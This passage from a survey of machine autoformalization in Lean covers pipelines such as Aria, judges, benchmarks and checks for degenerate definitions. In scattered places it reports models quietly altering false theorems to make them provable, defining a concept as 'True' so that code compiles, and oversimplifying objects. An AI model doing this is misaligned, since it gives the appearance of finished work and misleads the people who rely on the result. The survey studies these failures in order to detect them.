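The model chooses largely by name. Its instructions are to look first for a definition with a name very similar to the concept's. If there is none, it looks for a name that several theorems use in the same way. For example, if many of them assume `[CharZero R]`, then `CharZero` is probably the definition. The model is not allowed to pick a name that isn't in the search results, which should keep it from inventing one. It can also answer `null`, which is useful because models don't always stop searching when they should. In Vals AI's *proof bench*, a test of formal proving, a common failure is a long series of searches for a theorem or concept that doesn't exist.

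Aria then writes the missing definitions from the bottom of the graph up. For each one, the model gets the code of the immediate prerequisites and an informal definition, and it writes a `def` or a `class` without using `sorry` as the body. If Lean rejects the code, the error message goes back to the model, which has up to 16 attempts to fix it. Code that compiles becomes available to the concepts above it. At the top, the model writes the theorem statement in the same way, with `sorry` for the proof.

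One of the test problems, a conjecture in commutative algebra, involves regular sequences and systems of parameters. Aria found regular sequences in mathlib under the name `RingTheory.Sequence.IsRegular`. It found no definition of systems of parameters, so it built one from concepts that mathlib does have, such as dimension and maximal ideals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working alone, used `IsRegularSequence` and `IsSystemOfParameters`, which are plausible names but don't exist in mathlib.

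Nothing in this loop checks whether a new definition has the right meaning. Wang and colleagues tried giving the model feedback on meaning at intermediate steps, but correcting the meaning often broke the code, and the system went back and forth between the two kinds of error. They therefore check meaning only once, at the end.

### The wrong kind of ideal

Wang and colleagues present Köthe's conjecture as one of Aria's successes. With the variables renamed, the output is:

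```lean
def IsNil {R : Type*} [Ring R] (A : Ideal R) : Prop :=
  ∀ y ∈ A, IsNilpotent y

theorem koethe {R : Type*} [Ring R]
    (h : ∀ A : Ideal R, IsNil A → A = ⊥) :
    (∀ B : Submodule R R, (∀ y ∈ B, IsNilpotent y) → B = ⊥) ∧
    (∀ C : Submodule Rᵐᵒᵖ R, (∀ y ∈ C, IsNilpotent y) → C = ⊥) := by
  sorry
```

Here `⊥` is the ideal {0}, `Submodule R R` is the type of left ideals and `Submodule Rᵐᵒᵖ R` the type of right ideals. According to Wang and colleagues, `Ideal R` stands for two-sided ideals. But in mathlib `Ideal R` is an abbreviation for `Submodule R R`, so it means left ideals. (In a commutative ring there is no difference.)

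The hypothesis `h` therefore asserts that the ring has no non-zero nil left ideal, which is exactly the first half of the conclusion. The second half takes a few lines. Let x be an element of a nil right ideal and r any element of the ring. Then xr is in the right ideal, so (xr)ⁿ = 0 for some n, and

$$(rx)^{n+1} = r\,(xr)^n\,x = 0.$$

So the multiples rx form a nil left ideal. This ideal is {0} by hypothesis, so taking r = 1 gives x = 0.

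Aria's formal version of Köthe's conjecture is much easier to prove than the conjecture itself. If a solver proved it, somebody might wrongly announce that the conjecture was settled. Using `TwoSidedIdeal R`, which mathlib also has, in the hypothesis would fix the statement.

The only new definition, `IsNil`, correctly describes nil left ideals. The mistake was to adopt a near match from the library, and a reader who trusts mathlib and inspects only the new definitions won't find it. Two more of Aria's outputs have the same problem:

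- A textbook problem asks for a proof that a certain Galois group is the quaternion group, which has eight elements. Aria wrote `QuaternionGroup 1`. In mathlib this is a cyclic group with four elements, and the right name is `QuaternionGroup 2`. The formal statement is false, so a solver could "refute" the textbook.
- Another problem concerns a number system in which i² = A and j² = B. Aria wrote `QuaternionAlgebra ℝ A B 1`, but mathlib's version takes its parameters in a different arrangement, and this expression means i² = A + Bi and j² = 1.

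A translator can also make the opposite mistake and redefine something the library already has. Codex flagged Claude's work in the reductive-group experiment as a possible example. This mistake is usually less serious, because the theorem still means what it should if the duplicate is correct. But reviewers have one more definition to check, and the solver can't use the library's lemmas until somebody proves that the two versions agree. That proof can take substantial work even for simple objects. Mathlib has two natural ways to write polynomials in two variables, and as Wang and colleagues point out, Lean doesn't treat them as the same without an explicit isomorphism.

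Instructions that reduce one error tend to increase the other. Aria's instructions begin with similar names, so they favor near matches.

### AriaScorer

AriaScorer, the final check, is also built around a language model. It splits the informal statement into assumptions and conclusions, compares each with the Lean code, and labels it a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency. The score is 1 if every part matches perfectly and 0 if any part has a major inconsistency. Minor inconsistencies lower the score gradually, and the user sets the passing score.

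An earlier checker, LeanScorer, worked this way. AriaScorer adds a step in which a program extracts every mathlib term from the Lean code, looks up its definition and gives it to the model. This step caught both quaternion errors. Without the definitions, the same checker treated `QuaternionGroup 1` as the group with eight elements and passed the statement.

To test the checkers, an algebra PhD candidate who had contributed to mathlib labelled 69 of Aria's outputs, and a second expert verified the labels. They judged 52 outputs correct and 17 wrong:

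| Checker | Wrong statements approved (of 17) | Correct statements rejected (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| AriaScorer, strict | 2 | 10 |
| AriaScorer, lenient | 5 | 2 |
| Same checker without definitions, strict | 10 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 9 | 7 |

Looking up the definitions clearly helps, although 69 outputs from one algebra benchmark is a small test.

AriaScorer can also correctly identify a flaw in a definition but misjudge its effect on the theorem. Aria had to define catenary rings, in which all maximal chains of prime ideals with the same two endpoints have equal length. It also required the ring to be Noetherian, a finiteness condition that isn't part of the concept. AriaScorer reported a major inconsistency. The definition is too narrow, but the theorem was only about Noetherian rings, so the extra requirement didn't change the theorem's meaning.

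Deleting the requirement would have created a new error. The definition measures chains with `Set.ncard`, which returns 0 for infinite sets, so any two infinite chains would have counted as equally long.

### How well Aria works

Wang and colleagues tested Aria on undergraduate problems (ProofNet), algebra final exams (FATE-H), algebra from PhD qualifying exams and research papers (FATE-X), and 14 conjectures in commutative algebra. The table gives the percentage of statements that compiled and passed the strict AriaScorer, except for the conjectures, which people checked by hand.

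| | ProofNet | FATE-H | FATE-X | Conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aria | 68.5 | 71 | 44 | 42.9 (6 of 14) |
| Without the dependency graph | – | 54 | 38 | 7.1 (1 of 14) |
| Without library search | – | – | 43 | 0 |
| Without compiler feedback | – | – | 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 27.8 | 31 | 21 | 0 |

The 44% on FATE-X is probably an underestimate, because the experts accepted 52 of its 100 statements.

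A single attempt by Gemini is a weak comparison for a system that averages 17.7 model calls per FATE-X problem. Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained for translation and given 128 attempts per problem, is a fairer one. It reached 43% on FATE-H and 24% on FATE-X but formalized none of the conjectures.

Most of Aria's advantage on FATE-X comes from compiler feedback. The dependency graph adds six points, and library search adds only one, perhaps because the model can find the right names by trial and error from Lean's messages about unknown identifiers. On the conjectures, Aria needs all three components, but a difference between six successes and one is weak evidence.

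On FATE-H, the graph lowers the share of outputs that compile from 95% to 89% but raises the share that pass both checks from 54% to 71%. Writing each concept as a separate definition creates more places where compilation can fail, but the result more often matches the problem.

Wang and colleagues traced only one failure on FATE-X, the catenary ring, to a bad new definition. This is encouraging, but the dependency graphs on FATE-X average just two or three layers. Defining "cuspidal automorphic representation" takes many more, and Wang and colleagues expect errors to spread further in larger projects.

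### Other ways to find and fill gaps

Other systems concentrate on search. *DRIFT* (Zhang, Borchert and colleagues, 2025) splits a statement into short queries, one per concept, and attaches a guess at the Lean code to each. It retrieves the closest library entry for every query, then a few theorems that show how to use those entries. On ConNF, a set of 961 theorems from a research project with its own library, the reported improvements were about 42% with GPT-4.1 and 37% with DeepSeek-V3.1. The models were unfamiliar with the concepts, but the library contained them. When a library lacks a concept, *DRIFT* still retrieves the closest entry, which is a near match at best.

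In *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model first decides whether a statement needs a library search. The pipeline then revises the draft in response to compiler errors and a judge's objections, for up to three rounds, and discards statements that never pass. Pu and colleagues used it to produce about 367,000 examples, 31% of which needed a second or third round, and trained a small model on them. With eight attempts per problem, the small model passes a consistency check on 63% of FATE-H problems and 37% of FATE-X problems.

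That is close to the 38% that Aria scores on FATE-X without the graph, although the judges and the number of attempts differ. MathForm has no separate stage for building missing definitions either, so a fair part of FATE-X can probably be stated without one.

Divide and Abstract (DNA) looks for missing concepts across a whole collection of statements. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that DNA extracts the concepts that recur, arranges them in a dependency graph and writes one reusable definition for each. It then splits every statement into quantifiers, premises and conclusions until the pieces are simple enough to translate. Sharing definitions saves work and keeps the statements consistent, but a mistake in a shared definition affects every statement that uses it.

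DNA can only define relations that combine concepts the library already has. It translated 71.4% of a set of Euclidean geometry theorems, but people had already supplied the points, the axioms, the definition of a triangle and the notation.

Another approach is to train the model to preserve the source theorem's meaning. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang et al., 2026) requires the formal theorem to use the same definitions as its source, with no conditions added or dropped. During training, a complete proof of the wrong theorem earns a reward of 0.30, a correct statement with an unfinished proof earns 0.50, and a correct statement with a complete proof earns at least 0.90. The model therefore earns more for stating a hard theorem correctly, even with an unfinished proof, than for proving an easier one in its place.

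Jana and colleagues tested AIProver on theorems with no public Lean version. With four attempts per theorem, it raised the share of semantically correct results from 15.7% to 36.7% for the open model it is built on, and from 41.9% to 79.8% for Claude Code, which used it as an add-on. These gains come from the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Declining to formalize

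A translator who can't define a concept properly can decline to produce a statement. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the MathArena project, which evaluates models on mathematics, built a benchmark of 41 recent research theorems in Lean. The team had GPT-5.4 translate the theorems and told it to drop any that looked difficult to formalize faithfully or would need substantial new definitions. Two models then had to agree that each remaining statement was faithful, and a person reviewed it.

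The later checks are needed because models often don't give up when they should. In another MathArena test, the team altered theorems from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model got full marks for objecting or admitting that it had no proof, and at most half marks for quietly changing the statement, for instance by reinterpreting a concept and calling the new reading standard. A translator who adopts a near match does much the same thing. GPT-5.5 scored 72%, GPT-5.4 38%, and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%.

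The prompt in that test didn't mention that the statement might be false. When the team asked models to decide between true and false, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 61% of the false statements, up from 14% under the original prompt, but it also misjudged 19% of the true ones. Explicitly giving models the option to reject a statement seems to help, but also to cause some unnecessary refusals. The test used models from spring 2026 and asked them to prove statements, so it is indirect evidence about translation.

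Declining also limits what a benchmark can measure. If the translator drops every theorem that needs substantial new definitions, a high score is little evidence of how a system would handle such theorems. A refusal is also much more useful to someone with a particular question if it lists the missing concepts. Aria's graph already contains this list, since it records every concept that got a `null`.

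### Formalizing whole theories

A library that lacks one concept often lacks related ones. Min and colleagues therefore argue that AI systems should formalize whole theories, with their axioms, definitions, notation, lemmas and proofs, instead of isolated statements.

They mainly argue that translating single statements looks easy only where people have already built the library. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, can be stated in one sentence, but formalizing its proof took 11 years, during which the team had to build interconnected definitions and supporting lemmas. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project, had to formalize substantial parts of a new theory before it could state its target theorem.

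One objection is that a piecemeal method already works. Human experts write a blueprint, a detailed plan that breaks a theorem into small lemmas and definitions, and an AI system formalizes the pieces in order. The company Math Inc. formalized a strong form of the prime number theorem this way in three weeks, whereas people working without AI had taken a year and a half to formalize the basic theorem. Min and colleagues reply that mathlib already had most of the background theory, and that writing blueprints takes experts a lot of time. Their second point, made in April 2026, is now weaker, because in the Fermat project humans wrote no Lean beyond the goal.

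When a project formalizes a whole theory, gaps also turn up during the work, so a list of missing concepts made at the start is provisional. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that builds large Lean theories from the literature, with the classification of finite simple groups as its long-term target. Missing dependencies are found during proof attempts, and definitions that don't match the sources are found when the sources are reread.

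The main drawback is that a basic definition becomes hard to change once hundreds of results depend on it. In April, Min and colleagues found no benchmark for theory-level work. By June, *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) had supplied 1,271 tasks from a single Lean development. Pan, Szegedy and colleagues (2026) then measured how well definitions hold up as a theory grows, in *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*.

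They chose eight theories, including Markov chains and error-correcting codes, with 102 basic definitions and 410 later statements that range from simple properties to research results. Various models wrote the definitions. GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to express all the later statements using those definitions, without proving any, and reported each workaround it needed, such as a revised definition or a wrapper around an old one. A set of definitions passed only if no later statement needed a workaround.

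When the models worked from the textbooks' own wording, only 25% to 50% of the sets passed. With cleaned-up informal definitions, which spell out edge cases and unstated conventions, the average rose to 77.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the source text, as the *Annals* team also found. But Pan and colleagues used the later statements to work out which edge cases to include, so a translator who doesn't yet know what the theory will be used for should expect a lower pass rate.

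A definition that later theorems will reuse must pass a stricter test than one written for a single question. A definition of "catenary" that applies only to Noetherian rings would not work for a later theorem without that assumption, even though it was good enough for the theorem Aria wrote it for. A translator with one question to answer can reasonably define only the concepts it needs and accept that the next translator may have to start again.

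## How often machine-written definitions are right

A published success rate for definitions is only as reliable as the judgement of which ones are faithful, and some early figures are not based on any such judgement.

### Definitions from Wikipedia and research papers

Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *Autoformalization in the Wild*, collected 56 definitions from Wikipedia's machine-learning pages (Def_Wiki) and 30 from papers accepted at a machine-learning conference (Def_ArXiv). They chose machine learning because its concepts are fairly complex and unlikely to be in a formal library already. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama 3-8B (a small general model) and DeepSeekMath-7B (a small model trained on mathematics) translate the definitions for Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant.

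In an earlier version of the study, *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs* (2025), Isabelle accepted GPT-4o's first attempt for 5 of the 46 Wikipedia definitions in the test set and 4 of the 30 from papers. It accepted the same numbers from DeepSeekMath and none from Llama. GPT-4o did better on miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, where 25% of its translations passed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that definitions are harder than competition problems, but DeepSeekMath's results don't fit this conclusion, since only 3% of its miniF2F translations passed.

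They sorted most of the errors into three types:

- **Syntax errors.** GPT-4o invented a symbol called `\<mathcal>`, for example, by analogy with a LaTeX command.
- **Undefined items.** The code uses a name that neither it nor its imports define. This was GPT-4o's most common error and affected at least half of its definitions.
- **Type errors.** In one case GPT-4o put a number where Isabelle expected something true or false.

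Feedback from Isabelle helped somewhat. When the researchers sent GPT-4o the error messages along with advice on avoiding common mistakes, its passes rose from 5 to 10 on Def_Wiki and from 4 to as many as 8 on Def_ArXiv. Telling it only that the code was incorrect gained a single definition on each set. (The paper's headline gain of 16% comes from miniF2F.)

Library context helped more, but only when supplied as corrected imports. For each definition, the researchers chose the relevant library files by hand and used them to replace GPT-4o's own imports. This raised passes on Def_Wiki from 5 to 16 without changing the definitions themselves. On Def_ArXiv it cut the share of outputs with undefined items by 43 percentage points, but passes rose only from 4 to 7, apparently because fixing the imports exposed other errors. Putting the library's definitions into the prompt reduced passes. Even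 with corrected imports, they fell from 16 to 9 on Def_Wiki.

These scores are now history, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. They also count only what Isabelle accepted. The Bradley–Terry model, one of the Wikipedia definitions, gives the probability that one item beats another in a comparison. Each item has a positive score, and the probability is the first item's score divided by the sum of both. With the names shortened, GPT-4o wrote:

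```isabelle
definition bt :: "real ⇒ real ⇒ real" where
  "bt p q = p / (p + q)"
```

Isabelle first rejected this definition because GPT-4o had imported a library without real numbers, and accepted it once the researchers corrected the import. But the definition doesn't require the scores to be positive. For scores of 3 and −1, the "probability" is 3/2, so the theorem that it always lies between 0 and 1 is false for this definition.

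### MathAtlas

In *MathAtlas* (May 2026), Patel, Arias and colleagues scored both compilation and faithfulness on a much larger scale. They used a language model to extract about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. About 10,000 of these are definitions, and 49 of the 50 they checked by hand were properly extracted.

They also built a dependency graph with about 178,000 links, most of which connect a concept mentioned in one passage to the passage that defines it. The average dependency depth is 30, ranging from about 6 in books on set theory and logic to about 50 in books on Lie algebras and quantum groups. These depths count every earlier concept, including those that mathlib already has, so a depth of 30 doesn't mean 30 missing definitions. The depths are also rough, because some links are wrong. In a sample, 92% of the links between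 concepts were right. If errors were independent, a chain of 30 links would be entirely right about 8% of the time.

Two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, generated the definitions. They received the text of a definition, instructions and usually some examples, and wrote the Lean code without Aria's library search or compiler feedback. A definition counted as correct if it compiled and a judge called it faithful. The table gives the larger model's results as percentages.

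| | Compiles | Faithful, among those that compile | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 28.5 | 58.5 | 16.7 |
| Theorems, examples and exercises | 21.7 | 35.9 | 7.8 |
| The deepest items (MA-Hard) | 14.6 | 17.8 | 2.6 |

In the best result, about one in six machine-written definitions was right. Most of the others didn't compile, and the judge rejected about 40% of the definitions that compiled.

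The model did better on definitions than on statements. Even ReForm, a model trained specifically to translate statements, reached only 9.8% on the statements. The gap doesn't show that definitions are easier in general, because the definitions and statements cover different material and theorems often rely on assumptions made earlier in a chapter. Giving the model a few hundred tokens of preceding text, which could include some of those assumptions, slightly lowered both scores.

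The same model got 6.6% of definitions right when its prompt had no examples. Better instructions and graduate-level examples more than doubled that rate.

#### Concepts that mathlib lacks

Patel and colleagues used a search engine and a language model to look for each concept in mathlib. The generated definitions were correct 27.9% of the time for concepts they found and 16.8% of the time for concepts they didn't. The second figure matters more to a translator, who only has to define concepts that the library lacks.

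These two percentages can't come from the same run as the overall average of 16.7% in the table, because that average would have to lie between them. The paper's text also gives an overall score of 20.3%, which would fit if a little under a third of the concepts were in mathlib. The gap between the two percentages is probably real, but their exact values are uncertain.

The gap has at least two explanations. The models have probably seen mathlib in training, so they may partly be recalling its definitions. Mathlib also covers basic concepts first, so the missing ones tend to be more advanced, and correctness did fall with depth for both definitions and statements.

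The 2.6% on the deepest items mostly reflects statements, because MA-Hard has about 600 statements and about 100 definitions, and Patel and colleagues don't score them separately. At this depth, the judge rejected more than four-fifths of the code that compiled.

#### How far to trust the score

The judge was CriticLean, a model trained to evaluate formalizations. In a separate test, its verdicts matched the correct label for 80% of definitions. If it also misjudged a fifth of the definitions that compiled here, the true success rate could be from 11% to 22%. The rate would be near 11% if CriticLean mostly approved wrong definitions, and near 22% if it mostly rejected right ones.

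The models that wrote the definitions are a bigger limitation. One attempt by an open-weight model from 2025 is a poor guide to what a frontier agent can do in December 2026 with a compiler and a searchable library. MathAtlas is better evidence for comparisons, such as the gap between known and missing concepts, than for how often current systems succeed.

### Are definitions harder to check than statements?

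People often claim that definitions are harder for machines to get right than statements, and there are reasons to expect this. A solver can try to prove or refute a statement, but a definition by itself is neither true nor false. A definition may also rest on a long chain of other definitions.

MA-Align, the test of judges that accompanies MathAtlas, allows a comparison. It has 200 definitions and statements that gpt-oss-120b translated into compiling Lean code, each labelled as faithful or not. Patel and colleagues tried nine combinations of model and prompt. These four show the range of results, as percentages of correct verdicts:

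| Judge | Definitions | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, tuned prompt | 86 | 80 |
| CriticLean 32B | 80 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b, older prompt | 76 | 61 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned prompt | 68 | 71 |

Eight of the nine combinations scored higher on definitions. Qwen3 14B with the tuned prompt was the exception.

These results neither support nor refute the claim that definitions are harder to check. The scores are all whole percentages, so there were probably 100 items of each kind, and a six-point gap on samples that small could easily be due to chance. The nine results aren't independent, since every judge saw the same items. The definitions and statements also came from different passages, so the statements may have been harder. A judge's accuracy also depends on the proportion of items that are right, which may have differed between the two groups.

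Using only one generator is also a problem. If gpt-oss-120b makes cruder mistakes in definitions than in statements, the definitions will be easier to judge. A stronger model's mistakes might be subtler. Settling the question would require matching definitions and statements by subject and depth, and planting comparable errors in both.

Even the best judge misjudged one definition in seven. At that rate, a translator who needs a dozen new definitions can expect the judge to get one or two wrong.

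#### Finding the error

A verdict of "unfaithful" alone is little help to someone repairing the code, so Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, had models link each part of an informal text to the matching Lean code and mark every mismatch. Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating 460 items, some from MA-Align.

One example of an error comes from ProofNet, a benchmark made by experts. Its Lean version of a textbook result about inner product spaces covered only complex scalars, although the textbook establishes early on that scalars may be real or complex. The error remained until other experts revised the benchmark.

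OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best of the eight models at finding such defects. It scored 47.8% on a measure that combines the share of defects found with the share of reported defects that are real, and gives partial credit for imprecise locations. It found every defect in 34.3% of the defective items, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. These figures imply that it found the defect in about 70% of the items with just one. The model can therefore catch many bad translations, but somebody who fixes only what it reports will often leave another error in place.

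Astra was worse at noticing that it lacked information. Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding context from 85 items, leaving text with more than one reasonable reading. Astra recognised only 28.2% of them as undecidable. This is a particular problem for new definitions, since textbooks often state conventions once and rely on them for the rest of the book.

Proofs can sometimes replace a judge's opinion. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) describes a method that checks implications in both directions between a theorem statement and a set of auxiliary theorems, and agrees with experts 98.8% of the time. However, it checks theorem statements rather than definitions, and the auxiliary theorems presumably have to assume that the definitions they use are correct.

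### New definitions inside successful proofs

The strongest recent results on new definitions come from theorem-proving tests. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 341 theorems, chosen because their proofs need concepts and lemmas that mathlib lacks. The theorems came from 24 advanced textbooks and lecture notes, and each task had a budget of $200. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 (82%), and the next best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 211.

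Astra introduced new definitions in 206 of its 281 solutions (73.3%), counting only definitions that the finished proof uses. The median solution had three such definitions, and one had 77.

Human experts with at least a PhD wrote the definitions in the theorem statements. A second expert reviewed each one, and Arnal and colleagues checked them again with help from frontier models. Comparator verified that the solver hadn't changed them, so Astra's own definitions appeared only in proofs.

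Like the Fermat project, the benchmark shows that a frontier model can define the concepts a proof needs and prove enough about them to complete the proof. A solver that can't do this will fail on many research theorems, even when the theorems are stated well.

A count of solved tasks doesn't give a success rate for definitions. Astra may have written many bad definitions and discarded them when the proof got stuck, and the count would not include those. Nobody had to check whether the definitions it kept match the textbook, either.

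A successful proof is weak evidence that the formal statement matches its source. When Arnal and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 only the Lean statement and its definitions, it solved 200 tasks, compared with 204 when it also had the textbook excerpt. A model that does almost as well without the excerpt could easily prove a theorem that differs from it.

The experts also had to make choices where a literal translation would have been wrong. For example, one source omitted two necessary factors of ½ from a formula, and the experts formalized the corrected version.

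The benchmark also suggests that the one-shot setup in MathAtlas may have lowered its models' scores. On the 230 tasks with a single theorem to prove, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 with tools and repeated attempts, but only 6 when it had to answer in one go without tools. The effect on definitions is probably smaller, because they are usually much shorter than proofs.

Older proving benchmarks rely on human definitions too. In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) report that 38 of the 100 problems in FATE-X needed definitions that mathlib lacked, such as that of Gorenstein rings, with an average of 2.4 new definitions per problem. Specialists wrote these definitions before stating the theorems.

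### Proving things about unfamiliar definitions

Even a correct new definition can make a theorem harder to prove, because it lacks the lemmas that mathlib has for its existing concepts.

*TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 150 exercises from the Lean companion to Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many basic objects, including the natural numbers, from scratch. It paired each exercise with an equivalent that uses mathlib's definitions. Solvers got the definitions they needed in both versions. The table gives the percentage solved, with 128 attempts per problem for the two specialised provers and 8 for the general models.

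| Solver | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 49.3 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 41.3 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.0 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 60.7 |

Specialised provers scored about 26 percentage points lower on average on Tao's versions of the exercises than on the mathlib versions, and the general models scored 13 to 23 points lower. The provers did about equally well on both versions when an exercise needed no new definitions, but on the 34 exercises that needed ten or more, they solved 53% of the mathlib versions and 6% of Tao's.

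One exercise is to prove backwards induction: if a property holds for *n*, and holds for *m* whenever it holds for *m* + 1, then it holds for every number up to *n*. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved this in 64 of 128 attempts with mathlib's natural numbers, but in none with Tao's. Tao defines *m* ≤ *n* to mean that *n* = *m* + *a* for some *a*, so the prover first had to establish basic facts about addition and order that mathlib already contains.

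A solver's failure is therefore weak evidence that a new definition is wrong, because the solver may lack the lemmas it needs. The provers in this test are also much weaker than current agents. In AutoformBench, 93% of Astra's solutions included auxiliary lemmas, so it can build much of what it needs. It would take a new paired test to find out whether current agents still do worse with unfamiliar definitions.

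While preparing the exercises, Taylor and colleagues asked a model to extract the relevant definitions from Tao's files and make the result compile, but it sometimes changed the meaning. In one case it defined "Cauchy sequence" as `True`, much like the placeholder in the reductive-group experiment. Later, GPT-5.1 translated the exercises into mathlib's terms, and a further GPT-5.1 check rejected any version it didn't consider equivalent. Reviewers still found 33 issues, many of them subtle, in the 150 translations that passed, even though the exercises covered only undergraduate concepts and the model had an exact formal version to compare against.

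### Frontier models on statement definitions

The closest thing to a current test is the October study by Pan and colleagues. In that study, only 25% to 50% of the sets of definitions written from textbook wording supported every later statement without a workaround.

These pass rates sound little better than MathAtlas's, but they are for whole sets of definitions. Each set has about 13 definitions on average, and one flaw can fail the whole set. If flaws were independent, these rates would mean that a single definition was usable about 90% to 95% of the time. The rate for single definitions is probably somewhat lower, because definitions in a theory build on each other, so flaws are likely to cluster.

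"Usable" also isn't quite the same as "faithful". A wrong definition could pass if no later statement exposed the error, or if the model that reported the workarounds missed it. A faithful definition could also fail because it was awkward to use.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Pan and colleagues cite a case study by Ilin and Nugent in which only 1 of 62 definitions was both correct and reusable. They also cite a large textbook project by Rammal and colleagues, in which agents sometimes replaced a complex object, such as a manifold or a scheme, with an oversimplified one. *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, found that models reason about problems in words much better than they express them formally, and that translation into formal language was the main bottleneck.

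None of these studies had experts grade many definitions that current frontier models wrote for concepts missing from mathlib. Pan and colleagues also chose theories close to what mathlib already covers, so that no model had to build a large missing theory first. For a concept as deep as "cuspidal automorphic representation", the pass rate for whole sets is more relevant, but it probably overestimates how often a model would succeed.

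## Automatic checks for degenerate definitions

A degenerate definition compiles but holds for every object, for none, or only for trivial ones. Programs can often find one without information about what the concept should mean. The programs that need the least computation only search the text of the file.

### Pattern rules

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, had five models and a coding agent translate all 1,966 exercises of a standard graduate algebra textbook into Lean. They then ran eleven rules over the files, mostly text searches plus a few queries on the parsed code. The rules need only the Lean file, not a proof or the original exercise. These are the hits for the five models:

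| Rule | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 | Goedel-Formalizer | Qwen 3.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: the conclusion is `True` | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 85 |
| C2: the answer is a free parameter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C3: placeholder text such as `some_condition` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C4: a hypothesis is `True` | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C5: the conclusion is `True`, with a finished proof | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
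| C6: a concept is defined as `True` | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C7: an existence claim with no condition | 54 | 6 | 66 | 27 | 2 |
| C8: the conclusion is "P or not P" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C9: the body of a definition is `sorry` | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C10 and C11: `sorry` inside the statement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of declarations with a hit | 1.9% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 4.6% |

*Sage* (2026) explains where statements like C7 and C8 come from. Textbooks contain questions, but a Lean theorem must be a statement. A translator who doesn't know whether any integer has property P may write "either some integer has P or none does". This follows in one line from the law of excluded middle, whatever P is. The translator may also turn "Determine all x with property P" into "there is a set containing exactly the x with property P", which is true for every property.

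Only C6 and C9 are about definitions. They had 34 hits among about 16,000 declarations, but the prompt told the models not to define anything extra, so that count is a poor guide to what happens when a translator has to write definitions.

The rules match the form of the code, so a small change can get past them. C6 catches `def IsGood (n : ℕ) : Prop := True` but presumably not the same definition with `n = n` in place of `True`, which is just as empty. Lee and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 judge every file. It reported a `sorry` in the body of a definition 34 times for GPT-5, while C9 found none. Some of those reports may be mistakes, but a text search could easily miss a `sorry` one level further down, such as in one branch of a definition by cases.

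Far more errors, such as naming the wrong group or omitting a hypothesis, have no distinctive form that a rule could detect. The same judge rated only 45% of GPT-5's files faithful, although the rules flagged under 2% of its declarations. Lee and colleagues didn't calibrate the judge against experts, but judge error can't explain all of a gap that large.

### One guard after another

People usually add pattern rules after a failure, and the next failure has a different form. Porto's system, described above, went through five failures this way, from empty files to half of an "if and only if".

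The fourth, a `sorry` inside a definition, arose because Porto wanted statements without proofs. The acceptance test therefore had to allow `sorry`, and it did so in definitions as well. Lee and colleagues avoid this by accepting `sorry` as a proof but rejecting it in the body of a definition or inside a statement.

Seven files passed all of Porto's guards, and Porto then compared each with its source by hand. Four were faithful. Of the other three, one had a `sorry` in its central definition and one stated only one direction of an equivalence. The third came from a paper on percolation, the study of random networks, and defined the event being studied as the set of all outcomes. That event is certain to happen, so any theorem about its probability is trivial. A pattern rule could not safely forbid the expression for "all outcomes", because many correct definitions use it.

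If the translator had been required to prove that at least one outcome lies outside the event, this definition would have failed immediately, because none does. Porto is right that text searches can't find this error, but goes too far in concluding that no automatic test could establish that the definition is unacceptable and that human auditing is therefore unavoidable.

### Program analysis

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, wrote checkers that work on Lean code after Lean has parsed it and assigned types. Most of them look for places where Lean may return an arbitrary value because an input lies outside a function's domain. When the division checker meets a / b, it does the following:

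1. It forms the claim b ≠ 0.
2. It tries to prove the claim from the hypotheses in scope, using three of Lean's automatic tactics.
3. It reports the division if all three fail.

A hypothesis such as 0 < b therefore prevents a warning, even though it isn't stated as b ≠ 0. Similar checkers require b ≤ a for a − b in the natural numbers, and x ≥ 0 for the square root of x.

One of the algebra exercises shows what they are for. It asserts that for an odd prime p and a positive integer n,

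$$(1+p)^{p^{\,n-2}} \not\equiv 1 \pmod{p^n}.$$

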